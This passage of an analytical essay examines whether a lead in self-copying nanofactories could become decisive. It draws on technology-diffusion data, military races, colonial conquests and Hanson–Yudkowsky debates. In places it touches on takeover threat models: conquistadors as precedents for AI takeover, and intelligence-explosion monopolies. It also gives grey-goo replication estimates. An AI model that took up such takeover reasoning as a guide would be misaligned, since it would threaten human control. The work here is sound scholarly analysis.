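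The estimates by Fink and colleagues also show roughly how soon the quickest followers adopted a technology. Half of the countries they could measure took 54 years or more to adopt the telephone, but the quickest tenth had it within about a year. For cars, the quickest tenth took up to 12 years and half took up to 34. For personal computers, the figures are 11 and 14 years, so the median country was only three years behind the quickest tenth. If a nanofactory spread like the telephone, its inventor might face a serious rival almost at once, even if most of the world waited half a century for the technology.

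### Having a technology and having a lot of it

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated when a technology arrived in a country from how intensively the country then used it, meaning roughly how much of it the country used for the size of its economy. Over two centuries, arrival dates in rich and poor countries moved closer together, but intensity of use moved further apart. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones.

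Income per head in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of when technologies arrived and how intensively they were used into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about three-quarters of this increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains it in the twentieth.

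Fink and colleagues found a similar gap in use, with developing economies at 53 per cent of the advanced level. By their estimates, developing economies used spinning machinery about 86 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, but cars only 24 per cent. They report that developing economies have overtaken advanced ones in fourth-generation mobile networks, but their figures for these networks include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, and so are weak evidence that the gap in use has closed.

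The gap between countries in a given technology tends to shrink as the technology ages. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries converged by about 4 per cent a year within a typical technology, which halves a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's finding, because a country that starts late can spend decades catching up and still level off far below the leader.

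For nanofactories, the closest equivalent to intensity of use is the size of a country's stock of machines. Some of the usual obstacles, such as a lack of roads for cars or credit for buyers, would matter less to a follower, because a nanofactory could make much of what it needed. Comin and Mestieri also allow for taxes and for interest groups that use politics to limit a technology, and either could still keep a country from building up its stock quickly.

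### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

Eighteenth-century Britain used the law to try to stop its industrial techniques from spreading abroad. In 1719 Parliament forbade anyone to recruit skilled workers in wool, iron and several other trades for employment abroad. A worker already abroad who ignored an official warning to return within six months could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. In 1750 Parliament extended the rules to more textile trades and banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth. It added tools for cotton and linen in 1774, three years after Richard Arkwright set up his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. In 1781 it widened the ban to cover machines, models and plans.

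The technology spread abroad anyway. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, a German merchant, obtained Arkwright's methods with the help of people who had seen them in use, and opened a mill near Düsseldorf in about 1784. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship under a former partner of Arkwright's, sailed to America in 1789 without telling the authorities his trade. Working from memory, he had Arkwright's type of machine spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Lieven Bauwens, a businessman from Ghent, smuggled a newer kind of spinning machine out of England in pieces in 1798.

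Parliament lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824. It then licensed the export of some machinery, and ended the ban on the rest in 1843. British machine makers had argued for years that the ban drove away foreign customers and encouraged foreigners to build their own machines. The pressure to sell, the first step in the market argument, eventually changed the law, but the most important leaks had happened half a century earlier through emigration and smuggling.

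The lead lasted about 13 years, measured from Arkwright's first mill to Brügelmann's. The ban may have lengthened it somewhat, but there is no way to tell by how much. Britain still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles in the mid-nineteenth century, because it kept its lead in mills, trained workers and customers long after it lost its monopoly on the knowledge. The average country waited 117 years for spinning machinery, so a technology can spread to the strongest competitors within two decades and still take a century to reach most of the world.

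### Leads between military rivals

Governments have stronger reasons than merchants to catch up, and the gaps between the strongest powers have been shorter. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important, and puts the gap between the two countries at one month to five years. The table below covers five of his six and adds stealth aircraft.

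| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test of a two-stage design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
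| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | Just under 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft, in service | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | Over 33 years |

The gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. Bostrom gives a gap of 36 months for the hydrogen bomb, which fits only the Soviet test of November 1955, but his table dates the Soviet bomb to 1953. The 1953 bomb used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission, and counting it shortens the gap to nine months. He puts the United States four months ahead on intercontinental missiles, which is right for the dates the missiles officially entered service, but the Soviet Union made the first long-range flight more than a year before the United States. He gives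 a gap of one month for human spaceflight, from Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961 to Alan Shepard's suborbital flight that May. No American reached orbit until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

None of these corrections changes Bostrom's conclusion that rival strategic projects have typically been months to a few years apart. But all six of his examples come from a contest between two superpowers that watched each other closely and spent enormous sums. A leader whose strongest rival is poorer, or isn't trying, might stay ahead for much longer.

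Some of the followers also had help. Shulman (2011) points out that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, and that Britain had been a partner in it. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, followed by France in 1960 and China in 1964. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Without the spying, the 49-month gap between the first American and Soviet tests would probably have been longer, though any secret project of that size would give spies a similar opportunity.

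### Why some weapons spread faster than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains these differences by how much money and organisational change armed forces need to adopt an innovation. A weapon spreads slowly if each unit is expensive and the underlying technology has no civilian use that would help to pay for it. An armed force that can afford a new weapon may still fail to use it well if that means retraining its people, promoting different officers and giving up what it has always regarded as its main job. Horowitz expects these changes to be easiest for young organisations that spend money on experiments and define their purpose broadly.

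Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and extensive reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers in groups to launch massed air attacks. Few other navies could afford such a fleet, and even fewer could run one, so the American lead in carrier warfare has lasted since 1945. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation, so the main barriers were money and scientific skill. Suicide bombing costs very little, but Horowitz found that some older militant groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it, while many newer groups did.

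Established powers tend to stay ahead when a new military technology is expensive, but a newcomer can overtake them if using it requires reorganisation. A self-copying nanofactory would be expensive to invent and might then become very cheap, so the financial barrier could disappear after the first leak. The organisational barrier might remain, because an army that could make its weapons on the spot would have little use for most of its suppliers, depots and procurement officials, who would have reasons to resist.

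Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past century. They reject the common view that a latecomer can save most of the cost by imitating or stealing the leader's work. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts, compared with hundreds in the 1930s. Changing one part can cause trouble in several others, and engineers often discover this only when they test the whole aircraft. The knowledge they gain by fixing these faults stays in their heads and routines, so a spy who steals the drawings gets little of it. Gilli and Gilli contrast imperial Germany, which matched British battleships within a few years, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

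The history of stealth aircraft suggests that a technological lead can last even when the essential theory is public. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published much of the mathematics for predicting how edges scatter radar waves. An engineer at the American company Lockheed read a translation and used it to design the shape that led to the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service. The Soviet Union never fielded such an aircraft, even though the theory came from one of its own physicists.

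Still, stealth was easier to copy than the 33-year lead suggests. The Soviet Union collapsed eight years after the F-117 entered service, and for some time afterwards no rival could afford a comparable programme. China has since moved quickly, building several hundred J-20 stealth fighters by the mid-2020s and publicly test-flying two new tailless designs in December 2024. The American lead was also far from decisive in Bostrom's sense. Stealth aircraft helped the United States destroy Iraq's air defences in 1991, but nuclear-armed rivals could deter it as effectively as before.

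Cheap drones, by contrast, have spread quickly. The small attack drones that Russia and Ukraine use in large numbers contain civilian motors, cameras, batteries and radio parts, mostly made in China, and many cost only a few hundred dollars. Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024. That year Russian units began using drones guided through an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian units had their own within about a year. In 2025 even the United States, which had led in stealth, introduced a long-range attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136.

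The spread of drones is the closest military parallel to the market argument. Competition among makers of phones, toys and model aircraft had already made the parts cheap, and each side could afford to lose thousands of drones while learning what worked. Whether nanofactories would spread like drones or like stealth fighters depends on how much skill it takes to run one. They would spread like drones if a machine could turn feedstock into finished copies at the press of a button, but more like the F-22 if every copy needed months of adjustment by people who had built the previous one.

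### The dreadnought and the loss of an older lead

A leader can also lose an advantage because of its own invention. In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines that made it faster. No older battleship was likely to beat it. Britain had by far the largest fleet of older battleships, so it had the most to lose when they became obsolete. Germany, which had been far behind, now trailed by only one ship of the new type.

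Germany's first dreadnought, SMS *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Britain's first. British critics accused Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the design through, of giving up Britain's naval superiority. His defenders could reply that the change was coming anyway, since in 1905 the United States had authorised two battleships with a single size of heavy gun and Japan had begun work on a similar ship. If Britain had waited, its old fleet would still have lost its value, and it would not have had even a short lead in the new ships.

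Britain kept its naval superiority, although its margin shrank. It had nearly twice as many older battleships as Germany, and in 1914 it had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones. It stayed ahead because its shipyards could build faster and its government was willing to pay, and those advantages carried over from the old type of ship to the new.

If nanofactories arrived, a country with today's best factories and fleets might be in Britain's position, with the same reason to hold back as the established firm in Arrow's argument.

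### What European conquerors kept

In each of these cases the follower needed only to build the same thing as the leader. The diffusion argument is harder to defend when the leader used its advantage to take something and the followers got the technology too late to take it back. This happened many times during European expansion after 1492.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo examined three conquests. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and later took the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between about 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society with only a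 moderate technological advantage.

The Spaniards' technological advantage was moderate in some respects. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo noted that their early firearms took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of them gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for their success but explains only part of it. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. In his view, the Spaniards and Portuguese also had more experience of dealing with unfamiliar societies, and used it to judge whom they could threaten, befriend or deceive.

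Critics replied that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege and killed leaders as well as soldiers, and an earlier epidemic may have helped start the civil war that Pizarro found in Peru. One critic argued that a society that has lost most of its people and its chain of command hardly functions as a society, so its defeat is weak evidence of the attacker's strength. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even a 90 per cent loss would have left the conquistadors vastly outnumbered. He added a caveat to his essay limiting the lesson to times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

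Afonso is weaker support than this answer suggests, because he took ports and forts and mostly left the large states of the interior alone. Disease is still a serious alternative explanation for the two cases in which a small force brought down an empire.

Local allies complicate the case even more. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, along with 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo accepts that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and treats the conquest as a political process in which each victory won more allies for the next. But much of the fighting was therefore between peoples who already lived in Mexico. Tlaxcala, a rival city-state, had its own reasons for wanting to destroy the Aztec empire. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

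Even then, the Spaniards had only taken the top position in an existing order, and it was a long time before they governed most people directly. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that for years they did not speak the local languages, and that they relied on local nobles and collected tribute through existing systems.

These objections make the conquests poor evidence that a modest technological lead is enough to take over a continent, but they are less of a problem for the claim that gains can outlast the lead that helped to win them. Horses, steel and firearms eventually reached many native peoples, but the colonizers kept the land. When Mexico became independent in 1821, it kept the Spanish language, the Catholic Church and the great estates, and the Aztec state did not return.

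The spread of technology did help peoples who still held their land when it reached them. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to breed horses and fight on horseback within a few decades of the Spaniards' arrival. In a war that began in 1598, they drove the Spaniards out of their territory south of the Biobío river, and they stayed largely independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the second half of the nineteenth century. Learning to use horses and guns would have helped the people of Tenochtitlan much less after 1521, because the Spaniards had already taken their city.

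Conquered territory can also change hands again. Persian troops, with the help of English ships, took the port of Hormuz from Portugal in 1622. India recovered Goa in 1961, some 450 years after Portugal captured it. In the twentieth century most of Asia and Africa regained independence from European empires that were still richer and better armed. But no such reversal took place in the United States, Australia or Argentina, where settlers had become the great majority. Conquests lasted where the conqueror's own people and institutions filled the land, while a garrison or a colonial governor was much easier to remove.

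### Leads in things that copy themselves

No machine in this record could copy itself, so the record cannot show how long a lead in self-replicating machines would last. The nearest historical parallels are living things. Chinese producers had a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and Bostrom notes that the penalty for taking silkworms or their eggs out of the country was death. The monopoly ended after smugglers brought eggs to Constantinople in the sixth century, because the Byzantines could then breed as many silkworms as they could feed.

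Brazil lost its dominance of natural rubber in a similar way. In 1876 an Englishman, Henry Wickham, shipped some 70,000 rubber seeds from the Amazon to London. Fewer than 3,000 germinated, but their descendants filled plantations in Ceylon and Malaya, and by the First World War Asian plantations produced more rubber than the wild trees of the Amazon. The shift took nearly forty years, largely because a rubber tree needs several years to mature. Someone who stole a nanofactory with a doubling time of hours or weeks would have a much shorter wait.

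A single leak was enough to end both the silk and rubber monopolies, which fits the earlier conclusion about selling a self-copying machine. But the same rapid copying would help a leader who prevented leaks. The owners of silk and rubber could not use their growing stock to control other countries, so we can learn little from these examples about what such a leader could do before the first theft.

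Markets also mattered less in these cases than is assumed in the diffusion argument. Competition made drone parts cheap, and demand for exports helped end Britain's machinery bans. But the Soviet Union got its bomb through a state programme and espionage, Slater carried a design in his memory, and Wickham's seeds came from the wild. A lead may therefore last as long as its owner can keep the technology from foreign governments and thieves.

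A leader might not need long to secure a monopoly. Shulman argued that if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, sped up progress enough, gaps like those between the early nuclear powers would allow the leader to secure a monopoly with far less sacrifice than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly.

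## What a head start is worth when machines copy themselves

Leads of months or a few years over strong rivals have seldom been decisive, partly because the leader could not build much in that time. The United States, for example, had only a handful of atomic bombs in the first year of its monopoly. A leader whose machines copied themselves might build far more, since every new machine would start making others.

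### The head-start formula

Suppose that two groups each start with one self-copying machine, and that both stocks grow at the same rate. If the leader starts a time L before the follower, and τ is the doubling time, then at any later moment

leader's stock ÷ follower's stock = 2^(L/τ)

If machines double in number every day, a leader with a one-week head start completes seven doublings before the follower has its first machine, so it has 128 times as many. If they double every year, the same week gives the leader only about 1.01 times as many. A lead of 49 months, the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, would give the leader 17 times as many machines if they doubled every year. If they doubled every month, the ratio would in theory exceed 500 trillion, but the leader would run out of materials before reaching it.

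A leader can be far ahead of a follower while still owning very little. If each machine is a 10-kilogram nanofactory, the leader's 128 machines weigh 1.3 tonnes in total when the follower builds its first. A rival that knew where they were could still destroy them with ordinary bombs. Three weeks later the follower has an enormous industry of about 2 million machines, but the leader has some 270 million, still 128 times as many.

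A follower could catch up by starting with more machines. If it began with 128 instead of one, it would cancel the week's lead at once, and a rich state might manage that by building the first batch in conventional factories. A design that copies itself faster would help less. If the follower's machines doubled every 0.9 days instead of every day, the two stocks would not be equal until 70 days after the leader's start. By then each side's nanofactories would weigh about a sixth as much as the Moon, so both sides would run out of materials before the follower caught up.

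### One pool of resources or two

Suppose each group has its own territory, with enough material for about a billion machines. At one doubling a day, the leader uses up its material on day 30 and the follower on day 37. From then on they have equal numbers of machines, and the leader keeps only what it gained by using its extra machines before then.

Suppose that both groups draw on a single deposit that nobody owns. When it runs out, the leader has 128 of every 129 machines, or about 99 per cent. The follower's machines are just as good, but unless the follower can buy, find or seize more material, the leader's one-week advantage is permanent. If the machines took a year to double, the same one-week head start would give the leader only 50.3 per cent of the deposit.

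Most states on Earth are closer to the case with separate territories. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, Gubrud judged that most nations have enough natural resources to support an arsenal many times larger than any in history. But molecular manufacturing would open up places that few can exploit today, such as the deep ocean, Antarctica and space. He expected competition over these places to be the most stubborn source of tension between the leading powers, even between democracies that had been allies. Some would want to divide the new resources fairly, and others would say that whoever came first could keep them.

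A leader could also turn two pools into one by force. While it has 128 times as many machines as the follower, it may be able to take the follower's territory before the follower fills it.

### Drexler's warning

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warned that an assembler breakthrough could change the balance of power faster than earlier inventions had. Assemblers that copied themselves could become abundant within days. Engineers could design weapons on computers years before anyone could build them, so the first state with assemblers might already have the plans for an arsenal. That state could then confront its rivals with sudden, decisive force. Drexler also thought this force would be more useful to a conqueror than nuclear weapons, which can destroy a country but don't help govern it. Nanomachines might infiltrate a territory, seize it and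 control its people.

The argument holds only if copying is fast and the weapons work more or less as designed. If copying takes months, rivals have time to respond, and if the weapons need years of testing, the leader has many factories but few weapons ready to build in them.

### How fast a machine could copy itself

Freitas and Merkle compared copying time with mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial replicators, some built and some only proposed. Copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times as heavy takes about ten times as long to copy itself. The table applies the head-start formula to five proposed machines, treating the copying time as the doubling time.

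| Proposed machine | Mass | Copying time | Leader's multiple after a one-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed factory of Freitas's interstellar probe | 443 tonnes | 53.7 years | 1.0002 |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 1.01 |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxons" | About 20 kg | About 140 days | 1.04 |
| Drexler's nanofactory | 10 kg | Under 3 hours | Over 10¹⁸, if materials lasted |
| Freitas's minimal assembler | 70 million atoms | About 100 seconds | Materials run out first |

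Even a lead of several months would make little difference for large machines, which take between a month and a year to copy themselves. They would also be hard to finance. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings. That is about five and a half hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling, but 2 to 20 years for the large machines. Freitas and Merkle doubt that investors would wait that long for a factory that might be obsolete when it was finished.

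Drexler's figure of three hours for the nanofactory to copy itself looks optimistic beside the biological data. Freitas and Merkle's trend line gives a reproduction time of about a year for a 10-kilogram organism, so the nanofactory would have to be more than 3,000 times faster. They think nanotechnology could probably replicate at least ten to a hundred times faster than an organism of the same size. A nanofactory would have purified feedstock and a vast number of tiny machines working in parallel, so three hours may be possible. But its owner would also have to double the supply of feedstock and power every three hours, and the mines, chemical plants and solar panels that provide them may take much longer to copy.

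The fastest estimate in the table comes from Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which calculated how quickly tiny replicators could turn all living things into copies of themselves, or "grey goo". Freitas started with Drexler's design for a molecular arm, which would perform about a million operations a second. A device with two such arms and a simple computer might contain at least 70 million atoms and so take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but Freitas thought that was probably unachievable because the extra heat would make the machines less reliable.

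At 100 seconds per copy, replicators could in theory consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. That assumes they are already spread evenly around the world, have every element they need and never overheat. Freitas then examined each of these conditions:

- **Travel.** Replicators drifting on the wind from one release point would need about a month to cover the Earth. From 10,000 points they would need about six hours.
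- **Materials.** Living matter contains little sulphur, which existing designs use, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- **Heat.** Building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. To keep the Earth's average temperature below 27 °C, they would have to slow down once they weighed about 50 million tonnes in total, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

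The heat limit would protect a follower less than those seven months suggest. At 100 seconds per copy, the leader's machines would reach 50 million tonnes, roughly ten times the weight of the US Navy's ships, in under two hours. If a follower started a week later, the leader's machines would already be giving off as much heat as the planet could tolerate, leaving none of the shared limit for the follower's machines.

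Freitas also considered solar-powered replicators made from the gases in the air. He estimated that they would copy themselves every 2,750 seconds and could blot out the sun in two days. This calculation ignores travel time, so it applies only if somebody releases them in a great many places at once. He may also have overestimated the copying time. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, points out that he assumed a single radiation strike would disable a replicator, so each one in his calculation carries a thick shield against ultraviolet light. A sturdier machine could be smaller and copy itself faster.

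A leader would have little use for a machine that only made copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle note that replicators would eventually wear out or switch to other work, and switching early slows growth. If the leader in the one-day example puts half of its capacity into weapons from the beginning, its doubling time rises to two days, and a follower that only copies has as many machines within a week of starting. The leader does better if it copies for as long as it dares and makes its weapons at the end, but then it spends the first weeks almost unarmed. Freitas expected malicious replicators to follow the same pattern, multiplying quietly and attacking only once they were numerous.

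### What makes the advantage large or sudden

The head-start formula compares two stocks of new machines and leaves out everything the follower already owns. Hanson accounts for this in his scenario of self-copying plants, where he argues that the first group's advantage depends on what production cost just before. Suppose self-copying plants bring the cost of a product down to $1 a kilogram. For the same money, the leader can make twice as much as the best ordinary plants if their cost had already fallen to $2, or a thousand times as much if it was still $1,000.

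Costs might well have fallen a long way by the time machines can copy themselves. Hanson treats self-copying as only one possible route to plants so cheap that they usually stand idle. If ordinary automation made plants that cheap first, the invention of self-copying would change much less. The competition that usually spreads a technology could therefore protect the followers by giving them something nearly as good beforehand, even if they never got the leader's machine.

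According to Hanson, how suddenly the advantage arrives depends on the copying time, the lead time and the supply of designs that make use of the lower costs. The formula leaves out the designs, and even a billion nanofactories would be of little use without them.

### A hundred groups and a lead of one week

In November 2008, during a long debate on AI with Hanson, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued both sides of the question in his essay *Total Nano Domination*. He imagined a hundred groups working on self-copying nanotechnology, one of which succeeds a week before the others. He recalled a calculation by Freitas that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days, presumably the one for airborne machines. At that speed, the leader's machines could cover the planet before any other group had a working replicator.

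The leader's share depends on the number of followers as well as the length of the lead. If machines double every day and 99 other groups all succeed a week after the leader, the leader ends up with 128 of every 227 machines in a shared pool, or about 56 per cent. Each of the other groups has less than half a per cent, but together they have about 44 per cent. If machines double every three hours instead, the other 99 groups together get practically nothing.

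Yudkowsky then gave several reasons why the leader might fail to take over. Replicators are not weapons, and a group would also need something like fusion bombs or microscopic surveillance devices to govern the world. Those take a lot of engineering, so a week might be far too little time unless somebody had already published tested designs.

The difficulty of debugging counts against Drexler's idea of designing weapons in advance. Yudkowsky found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably cautious, except that Drexler assumes a faulty part fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Although programmers control every bit in a computer, it still takes millions of them to make software do what people want. Many faults in weapons designed in advance would probably appear only in testing, as they do with modern fighter aircraft. A nanofactory would speed up testing, since a new prototype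 might take hours to build and cost very little. Even so, designing in advance would probably work sooner for a better rifle than for a system that could occupy a country.

Yudkowsky also argued that self-copying would arrive by degrees. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. Freitas and Merkle call such parts "vitamins". A country that can buy or make one tonne of vitamins can build two tonnes of machines if the machines make 50 per cent of themselves, ten tonnes at 90 per cent and a hundred at 99 per cent. Yudkowsky thought that, with 25 countries in the race, none would suddenly acquire self-replication. When the leader's machines could build themselves from whatever was lying around, other countries would have machines that built themselves from prepared feedstock, and still others would be making some on assembly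 lines.

That is a good reason to expect the followers to be close behind, but a weaker reason to expect no jump. Going from 90 to 99 per cent closure increases the yield from each tonne of vitamins tenfold, while going from 99 to 100 per cent removes the need for vitamins, so growth that had depended on deliveries can become exponential. A country that closed this last gap a month before its rivals might pull away from them, even if they had all been level until then.

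Building a system that can make all its own parts could take a long time, though. NASA's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) proposed working in rounds, each time finding what the system could not make for itself and then adding to the system. Each addition has parts of its own, which the factory must also be able to make. Some builders might not want such a system. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler in 2004 used the word "autoproductive" for machines deliberately built without some key function, so that they cannot copy themselves without outside help.

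Finally, the other countries would still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky thought these would deter a leader whose nanotechnology was still crude. Gubrud agreed, and doubted that even politicians with fairly advanced nanotechnology would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal. He added that leaders of a democracy would probably recoil from starting an unprovoked war even against a large power that had lost its nuclear weapons, though a dictatorship might be less reluctant.

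A government might credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but hardly to stop a rival's machines from mining unclaimed seabed. A country that is behind could therefore keep its own territory and still lose almost all of the unclaimed resources.

On balance, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive smoothly and gradually, without any state ever gaining a sudden advantage, mainly because design would still be difficult after manufacturing had become easy.

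### Why close races could become less stable

Yudkowsky thought that races become less stable as each competitor controls more of its own supply chain, so he did not conclude that a gradual arrival would be safe. He guessed that if somebody sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because the country would have had no factories to make more of them. A nanofactory with a full library of designs might be enough, because it would not depend on existing factories.

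Small improvements would also matter more if machines could copy themselves. Today, a laboratory's report of a battery that is 50 per cent better rarely matters to generals, because building a factory for it takes years and many such inventions never reach the market. Yudkowsky imagined a defence chief learning that a rival would have the improvement in all of its weapons in five minutes.

An improvement in copying speed would matter even more. Suppose two rivals have equal stocks of machines that double every day, and one finds a way to copy 50 per cent faster. It gains half a doubling a day, so if it keeps the method secret for two weeks, it will have 128 times as many machines as its rival, the same advantage as a week's head start. If stocks doubled only once a year, two weeks of secrecy would give it about 1 per cent more machines than its rival. Lieberman and Montgomery's evidence is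 that industrial secrets tend to reach rivals within a year, which would be soon enough to limit the lead if machines doubled annually, but too late if they doubled every day.

Yudkowsky allowed that a local improvement would not carry any competitor far if they all traded their advances, or if each got most of its research from outside. But each competitor would have to trust the others not to hold something back. Trade in goods might no longer give them much reason to get along, since IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* predicts that countries that can supply themselves will have less incentive to maintain good relations.

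Gubrud was also more worried about rough equals than about a single dominant power. He thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead, and expected several to acquire molecular manufacturing at about the same time. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between such rivals, but self-copying factories would let each state enlarge its arsenal enormously at little cost, giving it a strong reason to start before the others. If arsenals doubled every week, a government that spent three weeks deciding how to respond would face a force eight times the size of its own. Gubrud expected whoever struck first to have the advantage once both sides were heavily armed and in close contact at sea and in space.

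## Whether one group could prosper without trading with the rest

A leader's stock of machines can double every day only if everything the machines need, including feedstock, energy, spare parts and repairs, doubles as well. If the leader buys some of these from other groups, its growth depends on theirs, and they can stop selling. The idea that one group could outgrow the whole world therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the group can keep growing mainly through its own advances.

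In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson stated this premise in two parts. First, a small group must be able to keep advancing its field without relying on advances in other fields. Second, progress in that field alone must be enough for the group to take over. Hanson thought the world had not yet seen a technology that met both conditions.

### The gains from a worldwide division of labour

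Hanson suspects that people expect too much self-sufficiency in the future because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. A product today may come from a distant factory, which bought its parts from other distant factories, which bought their materials elsewhere. All this transport is worth its cost because specialists who work near one another become so much better at their jobs. New ideas also depend on trade. Each generation of computer chips is harder to design than the last, but a richer world can spend more on designing it. Hanson adds that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

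Drexler's nanofactory would replace most of this network with a machine that needs only designs and a few standard chemicals. Hanson calls the idea "genie nanotech" and argues that atomic precision would not be enough to achieve it. When he wrote, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of national income, but its physical capital took only about 5 per cent, so cheap, precise machinery alone would save at most that 5 per cent. To save most of the rest, a factory would have to take any design, work out how to make it, check the quality, deal with the waste and recover from errors, all without human help. Hanson thought this required artificial intelligence far more advanced than any that existed in 2001. AI has improved greatly since then, so the obstacle is smaller now, although no factory yet works this way.

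Hanson accepts that economic self-sufficiency is physically possible but argues that people will rarely choose it, because although isolated groups are becoming more capable, connected groups are too, and they are still far ahead. That is a good prediction about people who want to be rich, but a government that wanted power might accept several years of relative poverty in return for factories that nobody could embargo. In a mailing-list reply in July 2000, Hanson conceded that the case for interdependence is not quite as strong for invention as for production, though he still thought it reasonably strong.

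### A factory that contains its own suppliers

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the premise in late 2008, in blog posts and comments later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company that repeatedly uses its tools to improve the tools themselves, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

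Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart controlled too little of what he depended on. He bought his hardware and electricity from other companies and could not make either of them better or cheaper. If a group produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent. If it produces all of that progress, it gains the full 50 per cent and can apply it to the next improvement. Yudkowsky did not think it would have been enough for Engelbart to make his own chips and power, because the gains from using computers to make better computers compounded too weakly.

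A nanofactory would let one owner control far more of the supply chain. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, so Yudkowsky compared the environment to an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts. If the factory could also make solar cells, it would have its own energy. If it could make more factories, an improvement to any one of these would speed up the others, and the gains would compound for one owner.

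A reader of *Total Nano Domination* objected that you can't bond just any atom to any other and get something useful. This objection is serious for a leader that wants to be independent. The atoms in soil and air are already bound up in compounds, which the leader would have to break apart, purify and turn into molecules that the factory's tools can hold. In the carbon-placement experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, chemists had to prepare a special molecule for every pair of carbon atoms. The leader would have to own the chemical plants that make such molecules, and the plants that make equipment for those chemical plants.

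### Automated factories can still trade

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Yudkowsky expected strong pressure to automate fully, because people cannot check each of the trillions of operations a machine performs, and because automating one step helps little if people still have to do the next. He thought operators would oversee larger and larger systems, and that at least some of these systems would eventually run without operators.

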